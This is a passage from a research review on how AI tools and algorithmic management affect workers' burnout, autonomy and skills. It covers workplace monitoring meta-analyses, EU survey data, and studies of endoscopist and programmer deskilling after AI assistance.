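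The BCG survey also linked handing over repetitive tasks to lower burnout. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers generally enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control, based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers. Murray notes in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* that the MIT researchers also see the freedom to refuse a tool as an improvement in job quality.

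Letting workers choose whether to use AI may not be enough to prevent overwork. AI was optional at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, but people still overloaded themselves. When a designer decided to write code, an engineer ended up with extra work, and once some people worked faster, others felt they had to keep up. Teams may therefore need shared rules, such as requiring people to test AI-written code before they submit it, or giving engineers scheduled time to review it.

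Ranganathan and Ye propose limits on the pace of work. Companies could hold back non-urgent notifications until a natural break, protect periods of concentration, and require a short pause before major decisions so that someone can raise a counterargument. Ranganathan and Ye also recommend setting aside time for people to talk to each other. These ideas follow from what they observed, but they don't report testing them.

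A little experimental evidence supports limiting parallel work. In the controlled part of *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), programmers reported a higher workload when they used both a chatbot and suggestions inside the code than when they used the suggestions alone, possibly because they had to switch between the two. The programming exercises were short, so this is only indirect evidence about someone who runs five agents all day. The drop in self-rated productivity among people with four or more tools is also consistent with a benefit from limiting parallel work, but those people may have had more complicated jobs.

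The evidence on training is thin. According to Rogelberg, BCG found less brain fry where managers provided training and support, though helpful managers probably reduce fatigue in other ways too. Armstrong and Shah found no consensus among companies about what training people need. One insurer gave thousands of staff access to an AI platform with a ten-minute tutorial on using it securely, which is unlikely to teach them when a draft needs checking. Makridis found that people who began using AI frequently without a clear strategy became less likely to feel they had the right materials and equipment. In the same study, a clear strategy more than offset this effect. Practical support may therefore matter as much as lessons on writing prompts.

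Employers also have to decide what happens to the time saved. Malinga reports that 66% of frontline employees who saved a lot of time with AI got little or no direction on how to use that time, which BCG treats as lost value for the company. But some of that time may make the job easier for workers, and a manager who fills every saved hour with new tasks could remove the benefit that made people like the tool.

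The best evidence that management can reduce burnout still comes from outside AI, from a trial in which Moen, Kelly and colleagues gave workers more control over their working time and more supportive supervisors. Similar changes are worth testing in teams that use AI. Researchers could give some teams protected breaks and a limit on how many agents each person runs, then compare their burnout with that of other teams. They could also measure mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Armstrong and Shah recommend for testing different designs of AI tools.

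Some remedies for careless use of AI could make exhaustion worse. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers plant errors to see whether staff catch them. This might keep people alert, but fear of blame already leads some programmers to read every line of code, and staff who knew about the planted errors would have even more reason to do so.

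## Does being monitored or managed by software reduce wellbeing?

Employers can use software to control a worker's tasks without changing the tasks themselves. A warehouse picker still fetches boxes and a call-centre agent still answers calls, but a program chooses the next box or call, sets a time for it and records how it went. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or evaluate work. It is best known from taxi and delivery apps, but the editorial *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026) describes its rapid spread to logistics, retail and healthcare. Electronic monitoring, which records what people do, is much older, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s.

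### Which decisions does the worker lose?

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD policy brief, lists 15 uses of algorithmic management software, including drawing up schedules, giving instructions, measuring speed and penalising poor performance. The table gives typical examples in three workplaces.

| Function | Warehouse | Call centre | Delivery app | What the worker no longer controls |
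|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Sends the picker to the next shelf | Puts through the next caller | Offers the rider the next order | What to do next |
| Setting the pace | Counts down the seconds for each item | Starts a new call as soon as the last one ends | Sets a delivery time | When to slow down or pause |
| Scoring | Compares items per hour with a target | Rates call length and customer satisfaction | Tracks lateness, refusals and ratings | Which parts of the job deserve most care |
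| Sanctioning | Flags slow pickers for a warning | Reduces a bonus | Offers fewer orders or closes the account | Whether to ignore the system without a penalty |

When software assigns tasks and sets the pace, workers lose control over the order and timing of their work. Many systems also determine the method, for example by giving warehouse pickers a fixed route or call-centre agents a script.

Scores and sanctions reduce autonomy less directly, by penalising choices that workers are formally free to make, and can leave them with very little freedom in practice. A delivery rider may be free to refuse an order in a storm, but will earn less if refusing lowers the rider's score and riders with low scores get fewer orders. Similarly, a call-centre agent who lets a lonely customer talk may lose part of a bonus that depends on average call length.

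A human foreman could do everything in the table, and Frederick Taylor's managers tried to, but a foreman can't watch forty people at every moment. A picker who lost two minutes because a pallet blocked the aisle can also explain the delay to a foreman, while under software there may be nobody to tell. Among managers who used these tools, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic.

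### How many people work this way?

Estimates of how common management by software is depend on how it is defined. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers and found that 90% of those in the United States worked for firms with at least one of the 15 uses of such software. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The definition is very broad, since a program that only draws up the weekly rota would qualify.

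Workers' own answers suggest that the more controlling uses are much rarer. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 European Union countries, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in late 2024 and early 2025. Employers digitally tracked the working hours of 37% of workers, and software allocated the working time of 24%. But only about 10% of employees received directions from software, and 5% said it set their speed. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* adds that employers monitored the calls or emails of 12%.

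Control is much tighter for people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. In a European survey of these workers, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). In *Algorithmic control*, Eurofound, the EU agency that helped run the survey, puts 43% of them in its strictest category, which combines heavy surveillance, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance.

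### How much does monitoring affect satisfaction and stress?

Two meta-analyses pooled studies of electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. Its figures come from a conference version of the study, which the researchers later revised for a journal. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples. The table shows the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

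| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to +0.08), 11 samples | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04), 16 samples |
| Stress | +0.19 (+0.15 to +0.23), 21 samples | +0.11 (+0.05 to +0.17), 34 samples |
| Performance | +0.05 (−0.01 to +0.12), 37 samples | −0.01 (−0.06 to +0.03), 32 samples |

These effects are small. If an employer monitors half its staff, a correlation of −0.10 corresponds to a gap in satisfaction of about 0.2 SD between the two halves. The two estimates for stress correspond to gaps of about 0.2 and 0.4 SD. The results for satisfaction look different, but their intervals overlap heavily and both include a slight fall. The meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so they don't independently confirm each other.

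On average, employers gain little from monitoring. Neither meta-analysis found a clear overall improvement in performance, although Ravid and colleagues found a small one (0.11) for the core task alone. Results can be better in some settings, and *The Invisible Eye?*, which followed employees over time, found that the quality of their calls was higher when assessments were closer together. But Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as private web browsing, among monitored workers (a correlation of 0.09). Workers may be retaliating against a sign of distrust, or employers may monitor more where people already misbehave.

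### What makes the effects larger?

Siegel and colleagues found the sharpest difference between systems that gave workers feedback and systems that didn't. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with satisfaction. Without it, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. This seems odd, because Hackman and Oldham counted feedback among the features of a good job. The reason may be that feedback from monitoring software also reminds workers that a manager can see their results. An agent who sees on a screen that their calls are running 20 seconds too long gets that reminder, whereas a cook who tastes the soup learns how the work is going without being judged.

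The link between monitoring and lower satisfaction also seemed stronger when workers had performance targets. The correlation was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without them, though the intervals overlap. Targets made no clear difference to the correlation with stress.

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. This difference is plausible, since some of the laboratory studies were very artificial. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no job at stake. But almost none of the workplace studies randomly assigned people to monitoring, and some relied on workers' own reports of how much they were monitored. Stressed workers may notice monitoring more. Much of the field research also took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised and may be stressful for other reasons. The true effect in ordinary workplaces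 could therefore be smaller than 0.16, though it is probably larger than in the laboratory studies.

The reason for monitoring may also matter. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring to judge performance went with worse attitudes to work (a correlation of −0.20), while monitoring for safety or administration went with slightly better ones (0.05). For monitoring to help people develop, the estimated correlation was 0.20, but it came from three samples and the true correlation could easily be zero. They also found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Another study, *Monitoring what and how* (2015), found worse attitudes when monitoring singled out individuals and was unpredictable.

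Ravid and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. None of the studies of monitoring used to develop workers measured stress. For monitoring used for safety and administration, the estimate for stress was 0.16, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. Monitoring that helps the worker might therefore cause no stress.

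### Do people object to monitoring or to the machine?

Most of these studies compare monitoring with no monitoring. Nikolova's experiment kept the monitoring the same and changed only who did it. In October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old who worked on an assembly line in a friendly plant with safety training and protective equipment. They rated the job, then read that the plant was introducing a system to watch continuously for faulty machines, missing equipment and signs of fatigue, and to give advice, such as to take a break. Participants were randomly assigned to read that AI, trained human supervisors or both would do this, and then rated the job again.

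The table shows how ratings of the two AI systems differed from ratings of human supervision, in SD.

| Rating | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the work | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social usefulness of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
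| Effectiveness for safety (neither significant) | −0.08 | +0.03 |

People thought AI would protect the worker about as well as human supervisors would, but still expected the job to be less satisfying and less meaningful. Adding human supervisors to the AI didn't remove this loss. Expected satisfaction differed by 0.03 SD between AI with and without human supervisors, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so adding them could have reversed anywhere from none to most of the loss in satisfaction.

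Nikolova thinks the objection is mainly about dignity and privacy, because the differences there were three to four times as large. That seems likely, but respondents who disliked AI may have given lower ratings on everything. Ratings of social usefulness were also lower, which suggests this happened, because a new safety system doesn't change what the factory makes and Nikolova had expected little effect on this rating.

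### Would the worker on the assembly line feel the same?

Nikolova cites research in which people's answers about imaginary situations often matched their real decisions, but a decision is different from how somebody feels after a year in the job.

A description that changes one detail also draws attention to that detail. Actual workers have wages, colleagues and physical discomfort to think about, and may stop noticing the cameras after a few weeks. Respondents may also have pictured an ideal human supervisor, but one who followed workers around all day looking for signs of tiredness might be more annoying than a sensor. Either effect would make the experiment exaggerate the harm AI does.

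The study could also understate the harm. Respondents read that the system was there to prevent accidents and had no reason to doubt it, but an actual worker would have to guess whether a record of their fatigue might reach whoever decides on layoffs. False alarms could also make the system tiresome in a way that is hard to convey in a written description.

About half of the respondents were not in work, and their average age was 55. This probably matters less than it seems, because the ratings of people in work didn't differ clearly from everyone else's. The experiment is good evidence of the reaction an employer should expect when announcing such a system, but much weaker evidence about job satisfaction a year later.

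### What do workers under these systems report?

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues used the Joint Research Centre's survey, which asked people about their own jobs, to group workers by the combination of monitoring and management by software they experienced. The table compares three of these groups with people who use digital devices at work but face little or no such monitoring or management. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), adjusted for country, sector, occupation, income and other characteristics.

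| Group | Share of EU workers | Stress | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software monitors computer activity and scores performance | 9% | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Software monitors physical presence or location and directs the work | 7% | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| All four of these practices | 2% | +0.18 | −0.30 |

Office workers whose computers were monitored and whose performance was scored were no more stressed than the comparison group. Problems appeared where software also directed the work, mostly in transport, manufacturing and similar sectors. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined individual practices in the same survey and found a similar pattern. Algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, most strongly where software controlled how people carried out tasks and how fast they worked.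 Outcomes tended to be worse for workers exposed to several practices at once.

This suggests that losing control over the work does more harm than having it recorded, which is roughly what the demand-control model predicts. People who used no digital tools fit this explanation less well, because they also had less autonomy than the comparison group (by 0.17 SD) but were slightly less stressed. Low autonomy may be easier to bear when nothing sets a fast pace.

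The largest difference in stress, 0.18 SD, is modest and applies to one worker in fifty. If software caused all the extra stress in the two groups whose work it directs, it would raise average stress across the European workforce by only about 0.01 SD, though it would still affect millions of people.

Software may not have caused all of the extra stress. The most tightly managed workers were much more likely to work at night or in a vehicle, and the adjusted figures don't account for either. The occupational categories were also very broad, so the comparison may partly be between delivery drivers and other drivers whose jobs are easier. Workers answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether their stress rose when the software was introduced.

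It also measured stress rather than burnout or depression. *The Rise of the Algorithm Boss*, from PEROSH, a partnership of European occupational safety institutes, describes burnout as a result of algorithms that push people to do more in less time. That is plausible, since Madsen and colleagues found that low control at work predicted hospital treatment for depression. But none of these surveys followed workers long enough to show whether algorithmic management makes them ill.

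### Why are the results worse in Eastern Europe?

Another paper from the Joint Research Centre, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), found that the harm was almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe, job quality was generally neither better nor worse under these systems. The paper attributes this to labour institutions, such as unions and consultation rules, which it says prevent the worst uses.

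Germany fits this explanation. It has a large manufacturing sector, where software often directs physical work, but relatively few Germans work under such systems. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have limited the use of the software. TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD, has an obvious interest in arguing for worker influence. Its *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* cites evidence from Nordic countries that the harm is smaller where workers have real influence over how a firm introduces the software.

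The contrast between East and West could have other causes. Eastern factories may do different work, buy stricter systems or have less money to spend on working conditions. A stronger test would compare similar plants of one company, some with works councils and some without, before and after they install the same software.

### Could software make work fairer or safer?

Software could allocate shifts more fairly than a supervisor who gives favourites the best ones, by rotating the heavy or unpopular shifts evenly. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said such software improved their decisions. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. In the British survey by Soffia and colleagues, frequent users of trackers more often reported fairer evaluation, but also heavier workloads.

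According to *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the OECD's longer paper on the survey, managers often said the tools improved their own job satisfaction, so they are not neutral judges of how the tools affect workers' wellbeing. Software can make managers' jobs easier by giving them more information and more freedom to decide, while leaving warehouse workers with less freedom.

The case for monitoring on safety grounds is stronger in principle. AI systems can detect dangerous gases, faulty machines and missing protective equipment, sometimes when a person would not. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list greater safety, better planning and higher productivity among the possible benefits of monitoring. But Nikolova's respondents gave their favourable views in response to a description, and accident records would be much better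 evidence. Researchers could compare injury rates at sites that introduce the same system at different times.

The benefit also depends on what else the employer does with the data. Siegel and colleagues point out that a location sensor can track people throughout the working day or be used only to find them after an accident. A firm that wants the safety without the stress could use the sensor only for accidents and write that limit into an agreement with staff. If it also used the sensor to time toilet breaks, workers might hurry, which could undo some of the gain in safety.

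Consultation is one way for workers and managers to agree on how algorithmic management is used. In a laboratory experiment, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) found that workers, managers and works council representatives could agree on a design that they expected to keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs, though they didn't have to work under it afterwards. Consultation in real firms may also leave out the people most affected. TUAC notes that 63% of firms in the OECD survey claimed to consult workers, but that they mostly consulted managers.

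## Do people lose skills when a machine does part of their work?

Braverman wrote about jobs coming to require less skill, but workers can also lose their own skills. Researchers usually study this by taking a tool away and testing how well people work without it.

People can do badly on such a test because they have forgotten a skill through lack of practice or never learned it while they had the tool. They may also still have the skill but put in less effort, perhaps because they are used to having help. The table shows how these cases differ.

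| | Before using the tool | Straight after losing it | After a few weeks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Could do the task | Does it worse | Improves with practice |
| Never learning | Couldn't do the task | Still can't | Has to learn it from the beginning |
| Trying less hard | Could do the task | Does it worse | Probably recovers quickly |

To tell these apart, researchers need to know how people did before they had the tool and after it was taken away, and ideally they would test them again later.

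### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

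Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

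Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the difference follows from these counts:

- Standard error: √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.0229
- Margin of error: 1.96 × 0.0229 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points
- Interval: 6.05 ± 4.5, or a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points

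The true fall could therefore be anywhere from trivial to more than a third of the original rate. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not change.

The fall also varied a lot between centres. The "after" column comes from subtracting each centre's earlier counts from its totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-free days | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
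| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

Centres that had been doing better lost more. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by ordinary ones. That would explain why centre 3 fell furthest, but not why all four centres fell. Still, the result depends heavily on centre 3. Across the other three, the fall is 4.5 points, with an interval from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 9.5. Much of the fall also came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant.

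### Did AI cause the fall?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. For example, the flow of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI.

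Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that this extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study counted diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by much less than the number of those examinations did.

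A more serious possibility is that the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) argues that other differences between the patients probably remain. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them, so no adjustment could fully account for it.

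The examinations with AI give some support to this explanation. In the later period, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when the software was on. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. Either the doctors had got worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already been weakened by using it.

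Zhou also notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors who hurried on days without AI would have found less, even if their skills hadn't declined.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues defend the short period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift in that time for other reasons. But the short period also makes it less likely that AI had eroded those skills. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to forgetting. In comments published by The Hospitalist, they called the result "a genuine change in behavior".

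The journal later printed several letters about the study. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, as if they were waiting for the software to point something out. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In their reply to their critics, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

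### Have other studies found the same?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

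| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the counts make a lasting fall of more than about 5 points unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

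The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their last period came about 17 months after their first, and they should have improved over that time anyway. That improvement could hide some harm caused by AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

The two studies can both be right, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the software, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a forgotten skill.

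One Japanese hospital had a routine closer to the Polish one, with AI in half of its examination rooms and doctors who worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed there over three years. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. Again, ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

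The Japanese data also raise doubts about using the adenoma detection rate to measure skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in those with it. They suspect that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura, in *Reply to Henry and East*, answers that the numbers are small and that the patients may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. If Henry and East are right, a doctor could keep a high detection rate while getting worse at finding dangerous growths, the most important part of the job.

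*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest the opposite, so a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists remains unproven.

### Learning a skill with AI beside you

People who are still learning a skill may fail to develop it when a machine does part of the work. In a 2026 trial for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a task using a programming library that was new to them, and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster.

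*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, gives the gap as 0.74 SD. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The assistant probably reduced learning, but the trial was too small to show by how much. The trial measured knowledge only straight after one task, and engineers who go on to use a library every day might catch up.

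Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Those who stayed engaged, for example by asking it to explain things, tended to learn about as much as people without it, while those who handed the work over to it learned less.

Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some students access to an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. The students who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher. Studying without AI raised scores by about 1 SD, so the assistant added roughly a quarter to what people learned. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15 SD.

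These results may differ partly because the students were studying for its own sake, while the engineers had a task to finish and could do so without understanding the library.

A medical study found a similar result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 examinations on their own, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during training.

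This evidence is weaker than it looks. It covers 6,000 patients but compares only six people, who were not randomly assigned to their training. The less experienced Norwegian doctors' rates ranged from 22% to 46% before any of them used AI in the study. With differences that large between individuals, one talented trainee could produce a 5-point gap.

Few studies have followed learners for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users who had reached major international contests showed no such link. The best programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or the contests may select people who had learned the skill properly.

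### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports randomised trials, with 1,222 people in total, of what happens when AI help stops partway through a session. People who had worked with AI did better while they had it, but about 0.42 standard deviations worse than the control group once it was gone.

In one of these trials, 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, and nobody could use AI on the last three. Those who had used AI earlier answered 76% of those three correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more questions than the control group, which skipped only 1%.

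Adults don't lose the ability to read during an experiment, so reduced effort is the most likely explanation. Working through a passage alone may feel slow to people who have just been getting immediate answers. But participants lose little by skipping a question, while an accountant or doctor who gave up so easily would soon face complaints. The trials are good evidence that AI can reduce persistence for a short time, but they don't show that the effect lasts or carries over into paid work.

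The table compares the three sets of trials. Negative numbers mean that people who had used AI did worse without it than those who had never had it.

| Trial | People | Difference without AI | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | −0.74 SD | Engaged with the assistant | Delegated the work |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | +0.27 SD | Asked for explanations | Had it write text |
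| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | −0.42 SD | Asked for hints | Asked for solutions |

In all three, people seem to have kept or gained more skill when they used AI to understand the task than when they had it do the task. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or able from the start, and would then have done better with any tool. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people an assistant that only offers hints.

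### Accountants without their software

At work, a loss of skill can stay hidden for years because nobody has to work without the machine. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose accountants relied on software to handle the accounting and reporting for its fixed assets (long-term property such as equipment and buildings). The software seemed to work well, but managers later decided to stop using it.

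The accountants struggled with tasks that had been routine when the software did them, which disrupted their daily work and the firm's wider processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that automation had weakened the accountants' skills long before anyone noticed. The staff and the firm eventually found ways to cope.

The case is closer to ordinary working life than a short experiment is, but it covers one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the firm started using the software. Some may have forgotten how to do the work, and others may have joined later and never learned it. Even accountants who had kept their skills would have found it hard to lose a familiar system and set up a new process.

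The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that AI might act as a crutch for trainee doctors and hide a lack of skill until they have to work without it.

### When does a lost skill matter?

Most people who use a calculator have become worse at long division, and few have reason to regret it. Calculators rarely fail and are easy to replace. People still need enough arithmetic to notice a mistake. Someone who types 380 × 52 instead of 38 × 52 gets 19,760, and will catch the error only if they know the answer should be near 40 × 50, or 2,000.

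Penttinen, one of the researchers on the accounting case, makes a similar distinction in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*. Firms have to give up obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but there is a danger when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in if the system fails. An accountant who signs off a report is in this position, as is a programmer who approves code that an AI agent wrote.

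How much a loss of skill matters also depends on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients, and now finds them in 32 with AI but only 22 without it. If the software is unavailable for 5% of examinations, the overall rate is still 31.5%, and patients are better off than before. The rate would fall below 28% only if the software were unavailable for more than 40% of examinations. This average is less useful for rare emergencies, because a single failure could do more harm than years of small improvements make up for.

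Automation affects beginners differently because one skill is often the basis for another. A senior programmer who no longer writes simple code can still judge whether a design is sound, but a junior who has never written any may not develop that judgement, which would make it harder to check the AI's work later.

### Can people keep their skills while using AI?

The most common proposal is regular practice without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with AI switched off, and want hospitals to separately track doctors' performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest AI-free sessions for trainees.

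The Polish study is a reason for caution about this advice. Its doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after the software arrived, and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, AI-free days alone were not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors got feedback on what they had missed, but none of these studies tested that.

Another option is to make help slightly harder to get, so that people try the task first. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and some could pay a small or large cost for AI help in the middle part of the experiment. Scores without AI then improved by 1.32 points for people offered cheap help, 1.66 for those offered expensive help, and 1.95 for those who had no AI. This order is what we would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is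 weak because even the largest gap, between cheap help and no help, could easily have arisen by chance.

A firm also doesn't need every employee to keep every skill. It could have two accountants prepare the asset reports by hand once a quarter and compare them with the software's figures. This would keep the knowledge in the firm and might reveal errors in the software that nobody else would catch.

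## Does losing skilled work lead to burnout or disengagement?

The argument that automation wears people out by deskilling them is a chain of four claims:

1. A machine takes over skilled tasks.
2. The worker uses less skill and judgement.
3. The worker feels less competent and finds the work less meaningful.
4. The worker becomes disengaged or burns out.

Automation doesn't necessarily lead to burnout or disengagement, because workers may not lose skilled work or may not mind losing it. A radiologist who hands routine scans to software may spend the time on difficult ones and use more skill than before. Another worker may use less skill and welcome the rest.

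Researchers have tested parts of the link between automation, the loss of skilled work, and burnout or disengagement, but no study seems to have followed the same workers through all three stages. Parker (2003), in *Longitudinal effects of lean production on employee outcomes*, came closest, finding that assembly-line workers lost autonomy and the use of their skills and became more depressed about their jobs. But their employer was standardising the work, not giving the judgement to a machine, and low mood about a job isn't the same as burnout. Abeliansky and colleagues linked robots to a lower sense of achievement among German factory workers, but they measured robots by sector, so they couldn't tell whose tasks had changed.

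### Do workers give up the tasks they value?

Ranjit and colleagues found that the tasks most exposed to AI seem slightly more pleasant than others, but people may not hand those tasks over. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used ratings from the same 202 workers to find out which of the 171 tasks they would most like AI to do. The study measured each task's pointlessness with statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". Workers' wish to hand a task over rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each additional standard deviation of pointlessness. They also thought AI would need less of their help with more pointless tasks.

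So if workers decide what to automate, they will often keep the work they care about. But skilled work can also feel pointless. Preparing and reviewing legal documents, for example, scored high for pointlessness, so a paralegal who hands that task to AI may well be happier despite losing skilled work.

### An hour of writing with ChatGPT

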